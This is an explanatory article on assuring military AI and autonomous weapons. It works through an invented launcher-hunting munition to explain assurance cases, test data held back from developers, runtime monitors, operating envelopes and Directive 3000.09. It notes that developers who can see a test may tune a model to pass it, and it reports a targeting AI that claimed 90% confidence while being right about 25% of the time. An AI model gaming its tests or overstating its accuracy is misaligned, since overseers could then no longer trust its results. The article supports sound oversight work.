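# Building an assurance organisation for military AI and autonomous weapons

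## What does it mean to assure military AI?

AI assurance uses evidence and argument to build justified confidence that an AI system will perform acceptably and stay within limits in its intended use. Armed forces use AI for tasks from sorting intelligence reports to picking out targets. The people who depend on such a system, or live where it operates, can seldom inspect it themselves. An assurance organisation would collect the evidence, judge how strong it is, and report to whoever decides on the system's use.

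Most of the public record on this work is American. The US Department of Defense, which since September 2025 has also used the name Department of War, divides the work among several offices. For example, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees realistic trials independently of the buyers, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) issues guidance on testing AI. The department's policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09.

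An invented weapon, the launcher hunter, makes the vocabulary easier to follow. All figures given for it are also invented. The launcher hunter is a loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. An operator sets a 10 km by 10 km search area and a time limit, then launches it. Its software compares camera images with the mobile air-defence launchers its makers trained it to recognise, and the munition dives if the match is good enough. Nobody confirms the target after launch.

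### The working vocabulary

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of them CDAO staff, define assurance in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. Confidence only has to be "sufficient" because proof is out of reach. Ruling out only "unacceptable" risks means some risk will remain, so somebody has to say how much is tolerable. Risk here combines the severity of a mishap with its probability, so one rare attack on a bus can outweigh many failures to launch.

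The "defined scope" corresponds to the **operating envelope**, the stated conditions of place, time, weather, targets and opposition in which a system has been shown to work and may be used. The launcher hunter's envelope might be daylight, visibility above 5 km, open farmland and two named types of launcher. A commander who sends the munition over snow has no assurance, even if it has performed well in summer.

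**Verification** checks whether a system was built to its specification. If the specification requires a munition to turn back at the edge of its operating area, engineers fly it to the edge and check that it turns back. **Validation** checks whether a system built to that specification meets the need. If enemy crews move their launchers every twenty minutes and the munition takes forty to reach them, it could pass every verification test and still arrive after the launchers have gone.

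**Test and evaluation** (T&E) covers both measuring what a system does and judging what the measurements mean for its use. If a munition hits its target in nine of ten attempts, evaluators must judge whether that is enough to let aircraft through. **Developmental testing** takes place during design, usually with the developer, to find and fix faults. For example, engineers might show the software thousands of photographs and discover that it mistakes timber lorries for launchers. **Operational testing** has ordinary soldiers use the weapon under realistic conditions to learn whether it works in its mission. A tired crew might plan the flight while an opposing team sets out decoys and netting, and the evaluators then count what the munition hits.

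An **assurance case** is a structured argument that links a claim about the system to the evidence for it and states the assumptions. One claim for the launcher hunter might be that, inside its envelope, it will attack something other than a launcher on fewer than one flight in a thousand. The claim would rest on the photograph tests, the trial flights and an assumption, for instance that civilian traffic in the box resembles the traffic in the trials. An officer who knows that the harvest has begun and the roads are full of combines can see which part of the argument no longer holds, which a stack of test reports would not show. Kapusta and colleagues consider a system assured only when the people with a stake in it have confidence in the top-level claim and have accepted the case for it.

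Separate inspections can miss a fault. In one hypothetical scenario, a penetration-testing team checks a robot for familiar software vulnerabilities, and a safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable. Neither checks whether a doctored image could make the robot manoeuvre dangerously, so it passes both inspections with the fault intact. The scenario is a fair argument for making one body responsible for the whole case.

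### Effective, safe, controllable

A weapon that "works" may be effective (it hits what it should), safe (it does not harm what it should not) or controllable (people can direct, limit and stop it), and a good result on one of these is no evidence for the others. If the launcher hunter destroys 18 of 20 launchers on an empty test range, that is some evidence of effectiveness but none of safety, because there was nothing else on the range to hit. To assess safety, testers would have to fill the box with fuel tankers and mobile cranes and count the **false engagements**, meaning attacks on something that is not a valid target. A munition that did well on both counts could still fail on controllability, for example by flying on after a ceasefire because its radio could not receive the recall order.

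Making the munition safer can also make it less effective. The software gives each object a score, and the munition attacks if the score is above a threshold. A higher threshold spares more tankers but lets more launchers escape. If the threshold is so high that the munition never attacks, it is safe but useless. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current title of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, not as achieving the "lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". Its term "unintended engagement" is broader than "false engagement" because it includes unacceptable collateral damage. For example, a strike on a real launcher parked against a block of flats could be an unintended engagement without being a false one.

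The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. By that standard, a launcher hunter with a jammed radio is out of control in flight, and the only remaining controls are the permitted area, time limit and target list that people set beforehand. Designers can enforce some of these limits with a **runtime monitor**, a simple, separately checked component that monitors the AI during use and overrides it when a limit is about to be broken. A monitor that measures only position and time can disarm the warhead at the edge of the permitted area, but it cannot distinguish a launcher from a tanker.

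The same memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. None of these four requirements explicitly covers harm to bystanders, which the memorandum addresses through a general duty to follow law and policy. Because reliability is defined as performing "as required", an assurance body could treat sparing bystanders as part of it only if the requirements include it. The memorandum also counts as assurance ensuring that no company or adversary can disable or alter a system on which US forces depend.

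### Who selects the target

American policy classifies weapons by the operator's role, not by how sophisticated the machine is, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). An **autonomous weapon system** can, once activated, select and attack targets with no further action by an operator. A **semi-autonomous** weapon attacks only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, though it may handle the tracking, timing and final steering itself. An **operator-supervised** weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operators can intervene and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

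Commentators often rank these by whether the human is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The ranking is handy but misleading, because a supervised weapon is still autonomous under the directive. The phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the policy, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

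Some of these weapons are old. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has carried since 1980, can detect, track and fire on incoming missiles automatically, because a crew has only seconds to react. A land version protects bases against rockets and mortar shells. "Fire and forget" homing missiles, also decades old, count as semi-autonomous. The launcher hunter differs from both because it searches an area of 100 square kilometres for a vehicle that its own side may never have seen.

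The Department of Defense counts a particular formation of tanks as a specific target group, but not a class of target or a model of tank. By that rule, an operator who loads a list of launcher types into the launcher hunter has not selected its targets, so the weapon is autonomous. Adding a video link and an abort button would make it operator-supervised, but it would still be autonomous.

The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is less firm for missiles that lock on after launch. These missiles count as semi-autonomous because crews follow tactics that make it likely that the seeker will have only the operator's chosen targets in view when it switches on. That reasoning fails if the same missile, with the same hardware, switches on over a wide area full of unknown vehicles. Anyone assuring such a missile therefore has to test the crew's procedures as well as the seeker.

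### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The department first issued the directive in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. It does not ban autonomous weapons. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 rewrite added clarifications, a flow chart and an advisory working group, but no major new limits on development.

The directive's central rule is that designs must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, settings and even functions of a single weapon. Judgment here means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which need not include manual control. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*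 (2026) says explicitly that the rule does not require a human in the loop. A commander who studies the launcher hunter's box, learns that refugees cross it at dawn and schedules the flight for the afternoon has exercised judgment, although nobody will approve the weapon's dive. The flexibility is reasonable, since defending a ship from missiles and hunting launchers across farmland call for different levels of human judgment. But the directive sets no minimum level, so testers have no threshold to test against.

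The testing rules are more concrete. The Department of Defense requires verification, validation, and developmental and operational testing for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whichever purchasing route a programme takes. The results must give sufficient confidence that the weapon functions in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that it finishes its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or get more input from the operator. Controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status, and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Changes made after initial operational testing require new tests to confirm that critical safety features have not degraded.

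The directive refers to "sufficient" confidence and "acceptable" levels but gives no numbers. It leaves the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Someone still has to translate these terms into a pass mark for each weapon.

Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, unless their use is exempt. DOT&E and CDAO have seats on the working group that advises those officials but do not sign the approvals.

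| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under Secretary for Policy; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Under Secretary for Policy; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment |
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that equipment, doctrine and training allow for it |
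| Time and area | The design keeps attacks within limits, or breaks off or consults the operator | No separate item; the general testing rules apply |
| Risk to non-targets | Design and planned use account for it | No separate item; testing must suit the consequences of an unintended engagement |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct bad behaviour |
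| Failures | The design minimises them | Protections are in place, and monitoring covers changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Legal review complete |

Approval covers the weapon as the officials reviewed it. If the army later wanted the launcher hunter to attack radar vans as well, or to operate in cities, and the change took it substantially outside what the officials had approved, both reviews would start again.

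Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review. Neither do supervised weapons that strike materiel (equipment as opposed to people) to defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases, or deployed uncrewed vehicles, against sudden or massed attack. Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel are also exempt. The launcher hunter fits none of these categories, because it attacks rather than defends and uses explosives. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, mines or unarmed platforms. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but this waiver does not cover the testing rules.

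Outsiders cannot easily judge how the review performs in practice. Officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons, as DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) recounts. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the government to make the reviews transparent and limit the waivers. It also objected that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has played an active role in the use of armed drones. Congress has since obtained some of this transparency for itself. The department must notify Congress of any waiver and report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

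### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, in NSPM-11, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and annual reviews after that. The requirements above come from the January 2023 text, so anyone who needs the rule in force can check the Pentagon's Directives Division website for a later version. By law, the Secretary must also tell the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain it.

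The order set off an argument over what the update should contain. A week later, Ruben Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, worried that a rushed revision might compress testing or curtail human judgment. He also warned that an enemy could deliberately provoke a hastily fielded weapon into killing allied troops or civilians, and that the United States could lose its bases in the host country as a result. The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the review into law and define "human judgment" more specifically. Systems would need human supervision, a means of intervention or termination, a fail-safe for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each target selection.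 Testers can check for each of these more easily than they can judge whether human judgment is "appropriate".

Meanwhile, the future users of these weapons are organising. Myers and Tucker reported in October that Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command with a component in each service (*Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). By early December, an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for the command, according to Vincent (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

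Analysts also disagree about what the rules should cover. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, argue that officials still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or a missile, while the choice of target is moving into software that merges sensor feeds and assigns targets to many drones at once. They want the definition to include any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is the software that commands one. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, agrees that the term has no settled meaning but would update the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

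Bondar and Mande have a point that matters for testing. Suppose planning software sets the search area for a launcher-hunting munition and puts it over the wrong valley. The munition could behave exactly as its trials predicted and still attack vehicles that no commander meant to attack, and a test of the munition alone would not reveal the fault. But they also say that the directive would then cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which is much broader than their own definition. Read literally, that could include a program that summarises intelligence reports, and three senior officials could not review all such software twice. A narrower rule could cover only software that passes a target or a search area to a weapon without a person deciding in between. This would include the wrong-valley case and leave the summarising program to ordinary testing.

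## What would the organisation do, from first requirement to retirement?

For a weapon such as the launcher hunter, an assurance organisation would have seven jobs:

1. Restate the mission as limits that testers can measure.
2. Rate the harm that each failure could do, and decide how much evidence it calls for.
3. Gather representative data and keep some of it from the developer.
4. Test the AI model, then the whole weapon, then the weapon with its crew.
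5. Assemble the assurance case and let sceptics attack it.
6. Issue an operating envelope.
7. Follow the weapon in service, collect incidents, and reopen the case when something changes.

The jobs overlap in practice. A trial flight may show that a requirement makes no sense, and the work then goes back to the start.

### From a mission to numbers

The organisation would begin by asking planners what would count as success, because testers cannot measure a goal like "destroy enemy launchers". Suppose the planners want to open a corridor for aircraft, need a 90% chance of destroying any given launcher in it, and plan to send two munitions after each one. If each munition succeeds with probability p and the two fail independently, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)². That reaches 0.9 when p is about 0.68, so each munition could fail almost a third of the time.

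It is a poor assumption that the two munitions fail independently, because they run the same software. Netting that hides a launcher from one will probably hide it from the other. The average success rate could then be 0.68 even if both nearly always fail in one condition, so the requirement should hold separately for launchers under netting, among trees and on the move.

The limit on harm needs similar care. Suppose the responsible officials will tolerate a false engagement on at most one flight in a thousand. At 500 flights a year, that is at most one every two years on average, which officials can debate more usefully than "acceptable levels". But engineers measure errors per vehicle. If the munition passes fifty other vehicles on a typical flight and its software wrongly matches 1% of them, about 40% of flights would include a false match (1 − 0.99⁵⁰, if the errors are independent). To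 meet the limit, the software could wrongly match only about one vehicle in 50,000.

*Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), is partly about this gap between engineers' measures and the mission. It recommends that programme offices start talking early with testers and operators about what to measure, and revise the measures as the design and the mission change.

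Ethical principles also need translating into requirements that can be tested. Jane Pinelis, a statistician, was the first test director of Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, and later the first chief of AI assurance at JAIC and CDAO, according to her CSIS biography. The trade site ExecutiveGov quotes her as calling ethical requirements "very qualitative" and saying that testers must turn them into something objective and quantifiable. The Department of Defense has five ethical principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. For the launcher hunter, "traceable" might mean that investigators can recover, within an hour, the image, score and software version behind any attack. "Equitable" is harder to translate, but one version would require that the false-match rate be no higher for the lorries common in one region than for those common in another.

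### How much evidence each failure calls for

Nobody knows how probable each failure is before testing begins, so the first rating has to rest on how bad the result could be and how much the software does without a person. If the launcher hunter fails to leave its rail, the crew loads another one, and factory sampling is probably enough evidence. If it misses a launcher, an aircraft may be shot down, so the organisation would want test flights against a team that hides and moves its vehicles. If it dives on a fuel tanker, people die and no operator has had a chance to object, so that failure deserves the most data and the most hostile reviewers.

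The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which DOT&E issued for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, likewise ties the scope of testing to an assessment of risk. Pinelis says in CDAO's flyer *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022) that different stakeholders need different assurance levels, arguments and evidence. For example, the launcher hunter's crew wants to know that the warhead will not go off on the rail, while the commander of a friendly unit ten kilometres away wants to know that the weapon will not attack that unit.

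These steps only work if the organisation knows which components contain AI. A supplier might sell an autopilot with a learned model inside without saying so. CNAS calls this "hidden AI" and proposes contracts that require suppliers to disclose their design techniques. It also proposes selecting systems for extra oversight based on the traits that make them hard to test, because vendors may report badly and broad definitions of AI also cover old, well-understood software.

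CNAS also argues that test-safety rules should reflect the different risk to life when no crew is aboard. That could allow the launcher hunter many more test flights, including rough ones that no safety officer would allow with a pilot. But a munition that chooses its own targets can still target the range staff's lorry, so the early flights should carry inert warheads.

### Data the developer has not seen

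The Department of Defense's manual separates the data for developing and testing a model into several sets by purpose. Developers train the model on one set and adjust its settings with another. They share a test set with the testers so both measure the finished model in the same way. Testers keep an independent set to themselves. It contains no examples from the other sets, follows existing defence planning scenarios, and includes faulty inputs and conditions unlike those in training.

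The secrecy matters because a developer who can see the test will, perhaps without meaning to, build a model to pass it. For the launcher hunter, a ban on shared images would not be enough, because a camera films many frames a second and neighbouring frames look almost identical. If one frame goes to the developer and the next to the testers, the software could score well by memorising one launcher beside one barn. The organisation should instead hold back all the images from particular sites, days and vehicles.

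Test results also leak information, so a developer that fails, adjusts and resubmits ten times learns a good deal about a test set it has never seen. The organisation would need to keep data in reserve, and according to the manual, the independent set should grow over time.

Pictures of enemy launchers may be scarce. The organisation could combine intelligence photographs, similar vehicles that allies own, full-size replicas and synthetic images, which the manual permits. But if testers make their synthetic images with the developer's image generator, any mistake in how it depicts launchers will appear in both the training and test images, and the tests will not detect it.

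### The model, the weapon and the crew

In May 2024, CDAO (2024) announced frameworks for planning tests at four levels: the AI model, its integration into a system, its use by people, and operational performance. (The department has since renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, according to Vincent (2026), *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.) The levels are useful because the launcher hunter can pass at one level and fail at the next.

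At the model level, testers run the recognition software on images held back from training and count its errors. The DOT&E manual warns that training twice on the same data can produce two different models, so a good score for one version does not carry over to a retrained one.

Integration brings new faults. Engineers may have to compress the model to fit the munition's small processor, and the compressed version may make mistakes that the original did not. Engine vibration may blur the camera. At this stage, JAIC's testers looked for functionality, reliability, interoperability, compatibility and security, according to slides from a talk, *Progress in Test and Evaluation of AI-enabled Systems in the DoD* (Pinelis, 2021). A launcher hunter that ignores position updates from another manufacturer's ground station would fail on interoperability even if its recognition software were perfect.

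Testers then add the crew. JAIC's framework for this stage covers how a user observes, decides and acts, and lists ways the partnership between user and machine can fail, including over-trust, inattention and "off-label" use. A crew might come to believe in training that the launcher hunter is always right, and stop checking whether the search area still matches the commander's order. In AFCEA's *Industry and Academia Emphasize Vital Role of T&E*, Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who now directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, says that 36 fighter pilots died in one three-year stretch of her service, all because of problems that testing could have detected, such as poorly understood pilot workload. Her account is a recollection given at a conference, not an accident study, but testing a component alone would not reveal faults of that kind.

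Operational testing puts all this into a realistic mission. Pinelis's slides recommend "tactical" testing: smaller, more frequent tests that each stress one part of the mission and build towards the main operational trial. The opposing team might use only decoys in one test and only jamming in the next. Engineers then find weaknesses while they can still fix them cheaply. But small tests can miss combinations, such as smoke hiding a launcher just as jamming cuts off the crew's update. That is a reason to keep the full trial at the end.

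Her slides also divide the decisions that testers must judge into perceptual ("What?"), procedural ("How?") and executive (setting goals). The launcher hunter makes the first two kinds when it identifies an object as a launcher and decides how to approach it, while its commander sets the goal. If later software let the munition choose which launcher mattered most to the campaign, the munition would be making executive decisions, and counting correct identifications would no longer be enough to test it.

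Pinelis accepts that testing will miss some failures, and concludes that they need to be "graceful". If the launcher-hunting munition's lens fogs over, for instance, it might climb, fly to an empty field and disarm itself. Testers can check this by deliberately breaking one sensor at a time and recording what the munition does.

The manual has a large gap because it excludes reinforcement learning (training by trial and error towards a reward), generative AI and other advanced types of AI until test procedures for them mature. If the launcher hunter's makers used reinforcement learning to teach it to search, the organisation would have to devise that part of the test itself.

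### A fragment of the assurance case

Suppose the organisation wants to support the top claim that, inside its operating envelope, the launcher hunter makes a false engagement on fewer than one flight in a thousand, or ten in 10,000. The organisation divides that allowance among three sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Allowance per 10,000 flights | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The software wrongly matches at most one in 100,000 of the other vehicles it passes | 5 | Images from sites the developer never saw; the same images on the munition's own processor; flights over real traffic with an inert warhead |
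| The munition does not attack outside its search area or after its time limit | 1 | Review of the runtime monitor's code; bench tests with false position signals; flights to the boundary |
| A wrongly set search area does not lead to an attack | 2 | Planning exercises with tired crews; records of errors that a second crew member caught or missed |

The case assumes that the munition passes no more than fifty other vehicles per flight and that they resemble the vehicles in the test images. If either assumption is wrong, the case could fail.

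The allowances add up to eight, which leaves a small margin. Adding them is valid even if the failures tend to occur together, because the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate chances. But the sub-claims have to cover every way a false engagement could happen. A reviewer might ask what happens if a friendly unit drives a captured launcher through the search area. None of the three sub-claims covers that, so the case would need a fourth.

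Some evidence is also harder to gather. Testers can get hundreds of thousands of vehicles from recorded images, but no army will run enough planning exercises to show that crews cause trouble on only two flights in 10,000. The organisation could instead ask for a design change, such as planning software that rejects any search area that differs from the commander's signed order. Testers can check a rule like that far more thoroughly than they can check how tired crews behave.

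Suppose the fighting blocks a main road and the munition passes 500 vehicles instead of 50. At one error per 100,000 vehicles, the software would make a false match on about one flight in 200, five times the limit, even though the software, monitor and crew were all still performing as claimed.

Kapusta and colleagues want developers to settle the types of evidence and the method of review before assessments begin. That makes it harder to accept weaker evidence later if the programme runs into trouble.

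### An envelope in place of a pass

A commander would need to know where the launcher hunter works, not only that it passed, so the operating envelope would set limits on terrain, light, visibility and launcher type. It would also limit traffic to what the assurance case assumes, which is no more than fifty other vehicles on the route. It would give the software version and an expiry date. A second tier might allow busier roads if an operator has a working video link and can abort the attack.

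The envelope should also separate conditions in which the weapon did badly from conditions in which nobody has tested it. Suppose the launcher hunter confused tankers with launchers at dusk and has never flown over snow. Both conditions lie outside the envelope, but a commander in an emergency would want to know that the weapon has already made errors at dusk and is untested over snow.

Each limit needs someone or something to enforce it. The runtime monitor can enforce the search area and time limit, and the crew can measure visibility before launch. The traffic limit depends on an intelligence officer's estimate, which may be hours old, so it should have a wider margin than the others. Crews also have to remember the limits under pressure. JAIC's framework includes testing "envelope understanding", and the organisation could test this by giving crews a dozen weather reports and maps and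 recording how often they launch when they should not.

### After fielding

Kapusta and colleagues consider a system assured only while it stays within its scope and remains effective, and its risks stay acceptable. Under their framework, users and developers monitor the system's performance and surroundings, gather feedback from operators, control which versions are in use and deal with incidents. The system is reassessed at regular intervals, after major changes, and when someone finds a risk that was not anticipated in the assurance case.

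The launcher hunter is hard to monitor because a successful attack destroys the camera along with the target. Its designers would have to make it transmit the last image and the score before impact. Jamming will block that transmission on some of the hardest flights, so the records will make the weapon look better than it is. Its own side may not see what it hit, so the organisation would need satellite images, reports from troops and, where it can get them, accounts from local people.

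Counting false engagements alone would give a warning far too late. At 500 flights a year, a weapon that exactly meets its limit makes one false engagement every two years, and a weapon five times worse makes five in the same period. Near misses, which are objects that score just below the attack threshold, accumulate faster. If the trials produced two per flight and flights in service start producing nine, the traffic, the season or the enemy's camouflage has probably changed. The organisation could narrow the envelope while it finds out which.

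An incident should lead to action beyond the unit that had it. If one launcher hunter dives on a mobile crane, every crew with the same software needs to know that day, and the organisation may have to suspend flights near building sites until engineers find the cause. The organisation then adds the crane's image to the held-back data. A software fix reopens the case, because Directive 3000.09 requires new tests after changes and a fix for cranes may make the software worse at recognising launchers.

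The same process covers retirement. A munition's explosives can stay in good order for ten years in a depot while the vehicles in use outside change completely, so the evidence may go out of date before the warhead does. The organisation would withdraw the envelope when the enemy has replaced the launchers or when nobody can update the software. It should also stop engineers from moving the old recognition software into a new drone and citing the old case, because a different camera and flying height would make it a different system.

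### Pinelis on what the job requires

Pinelis's 2021 slides divide the work into research, frameworks and resources. Researchers have to invent ways to measure and analyse AI systems, because testers can try only a fraction of the situations a system may encounter, and generalising from the results is "difficult to impossible". Frameworks let non-experts draft a reasonable first test plan. Resources include instruments, ranges, data infrastructure and automated analysis.

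The slides also list a roadmap that JAIC was building with DOT&E. It called for testing from "cradle to grave", common tools, long-term partnerships with industry, universities and allies, and a workforce ready for its mission in both AI and testing. Pinelis presented this as a military advantage, arguing that the United States did not need to be fastest if it could develop AI fast enough and better. She was making the case for her own office, but the following year she said that no system would ever be perfect and that the technology must be "an asset and not a liability", according to GovCIO Media's *DOD CDAO Defines AI Goals For Warfighter Support* (2022).

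She expected the methods to spread across the whole department about two years after the 2021 talk. CDAO's frameworks did appear in 2024, but the means to carry them out seem to have lagged behind. By the time of the AFCEA panel, she had moved to Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory and was still calling for an enforced testing policy, simulations that mix live and virtual elements, and somewhere to store test data. She wanted developers to test early, before they build on a mistake, and then often and repeatably.

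### Where the published guides differ

The Pentagon has plenty of guidance. Its research and engineering office alone published two long handbooks within eight months: the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). The framework from Kapusta and colleagues, the CDAO frameworks and the CNAS recommendations take three different approaches to the problem.

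| | Kapusta and colleagues | CDAO frameworks | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main product | An assurance case, and a plan to keep it valid | A test strategy at four levels | Eight recommendations for changing how the department works |
| Who would act | Developers, with stakeholders who accept the case | Testers | Contracting, policy, engineering and test offices |
| Use for the launcher hunter | Ties image tests and crew errors to one claim | Helps testers plan what to measure at each level | Brings hidden AI to light and supplies shared simulators |

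The two approaches are fairly compatible, but they differ on when to fix the criteria. Kapusta and colleagues define the claims and the rules for accepting them in a preparatory phase, though they allow for later revision. CNAS wants the measures to keep evolving, as they do at good software companies. Both approaches have merit, but early criteria may measure the wrong thing, and a programme that keeps revising its measures can drift towards the ones it already passes. A sensible compromise would let engineers revise technical measures, such as the error rate per vehicle, but fix the limit on false engagements before anyone opens the held-back data.

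They also propose different ways to reduce duplicated work. Kapusta and colleagues complain that separate safety, security and ethics reviews make developers repeat tests, and propose reusing existing documents in a single argument. CNAS proposes that the department supply common, validated simulation tools so that programmes stop building their own. Reuse saves time, but a fault in a shared simulator's model of smoke, for example, would distort the results of every programme that relied on it.

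The framework from Kapusta and colleagues leaves others to decide how much risk is acceptable, which test methods to use, and who does what. A developer could therefore follow every step and still set a safety target that is easy to meet. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* finds that the department lacks standard and comprehensive safety benchmarks for AI. Officials would therefore have to set the launcher hunter's figure of one flight in a thousand and be willing to defend it.

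### What to own and what to borrow

The organisation should own the things that would lose their value if someone else held them: first the test images it holds back from manufacturers, then the incident records and the test harness, the software that feeds data to a model and scores its answers. If the launcher hunter's manufacturer ran the harness, it would soon have the images too. JAIC bought a harness in 2020 for its logistics projects and, by its own account at the time, used representative data to compare vendors' models.

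The organisation can own the harness without writing all of it. CDAO says its Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability offers shared products for testing models and making the results reproducible. MeriTalk (2020) reported that the General Services Administration, a civilian agency, helped JAIC develop "automated and repeatable testing".

The organisation would book ranges, aircraft and opposing forces from the armed services, because they are too expensive to keep for its own use. Simulators can be shared, provided that somebody compares their predictions with real flights. Red teams, which attack a system as an enemy would, work best with a permanent leader who remembers which tricks fooled the last munition and outsiders who bring tricks that nobody inside has thought of. Pinelis's slides credit much of the research on this to DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and MITRE, a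 non-profit research organisation. They also list Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory among the contributors to work on assurance cases.

The organisation could buy labelled data and specialist tests from contractors. JAIC planned a standing purchase agreement, open to the whole department, that covered data preparation, test harnesses, human-factors trials and attacks on AI models. But a company that tests recognition software may also sell it, or hope to, so the organisation would need to know its contractors' other customers before handing over any images.

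People are the scarcest resource. Jon Elliott, then CDAO's head of testing, told DefenseScoop that the workforce was "critical" and that test experts were always in high demand. JAIC had been advertising for testers and analysts two years before CDAO existed. The shortage is worst for people who have enough statistics to design a trial, enough machine learning to guess where a model will break, and enough military experience to know how a launcher crew hides. Contractors can fly the sorties, so an organisation with only a handful of these people should assign them to requirements and held-back data. Even a well-flown trial is of little use to the commander if it tests the wrong requirement.

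## Why are weapons that choose their own targets so hard to test?

Engineers can test-fire an ordinary artillery shell at a few ranges and temperatures and predict fairly well how it will fly at those in between, because the same physics governs every shot. They cannot do this with image-recognition software. The launcher hunter might recognise a launcher from 40 and 60 degrees above the horizon, yet miss it at 50 because a shadow falls across the cab. Everything built with machine learning has this weakness, including software that reads medical scans. The problem is worse for a weapon, because testers cannot put civilians in the search area and nobody can undo a mistaken attack.

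### More conditions than anyone can list

Suppose testers describe each flight by ten conditions, such as light, season, ground cover and traffic, and allow five settings for each. That gives nearly ten million combinations (5¹⁰). At 500 flights a year, testing each one once would take almost 20,000 years. So testers take a sample and hope that the combinations they skipped resemble the ones they flew. Their list also leaves out anything nobody thought of, such as a fairground ride folded onto a lorry.

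*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, a 2023 article on the ethics of developing such weapons, accepts that conventional weapons present some of this difficulty too. But AI-enabled weapons do more complex tasks in less predictable surroundings, and their failures are harder to foresee. According to the article, this makes it harder for testers to work out which settings a weapon should be confined to. Nobody can be sure, for example, where the launcher hunter's operating envelope should end.

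ARLIS's *Should you Rely on That AI?*, the report of a 2021 workshop at a University of Maryland laboratory, proposes using simulation to find the conditions where performance starts to change, then running real trials under those conditions. With the launcher hunter, testers might lower a simulated sun until the match scores drop, then schedule range trials for the time of evening when the sun is that low. This is a good way to explore conditions already on the list, but it will not reveal problems nobody thought to list, such as the fairground ride.

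The US military faced an unlisted battlefield in February 2022, as Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Project Maven, describes in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*. When American staff set up a targeting cell to help Ukraine, their algorithms were unsuited to the country, to snow and to tanks. The staff gathered more satellite images, had companies retrain the algorithms overnight, and began to find Russian vehicles on the road to Kyiv. Engineers can sometimes fix a gap this quickly, but a model retrained overnight has little test evidence behind it. In this case, Ukrainian forces decided what to do with each sighting, whereas nobody makes that decision for the launcher hunter.

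### Too few pictures of the enemy's equipment

An army testing a weapon that targets missile launchers cannot photograph an enemy's launcher from every angle it needs, whereas a self-driving car company that needs more pictures of pedestrians can send out more cars. The army may have thousands of satellite images of the launcher but almost none taken from the height at which a small drone flies.

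An experimental Air Force targeting program did well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. The Air Force then gave it data from a second sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, disclosed the results in 2021, as Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. He said that the program was right perhaps 25% of the time on the second sensor's data, and that "it was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

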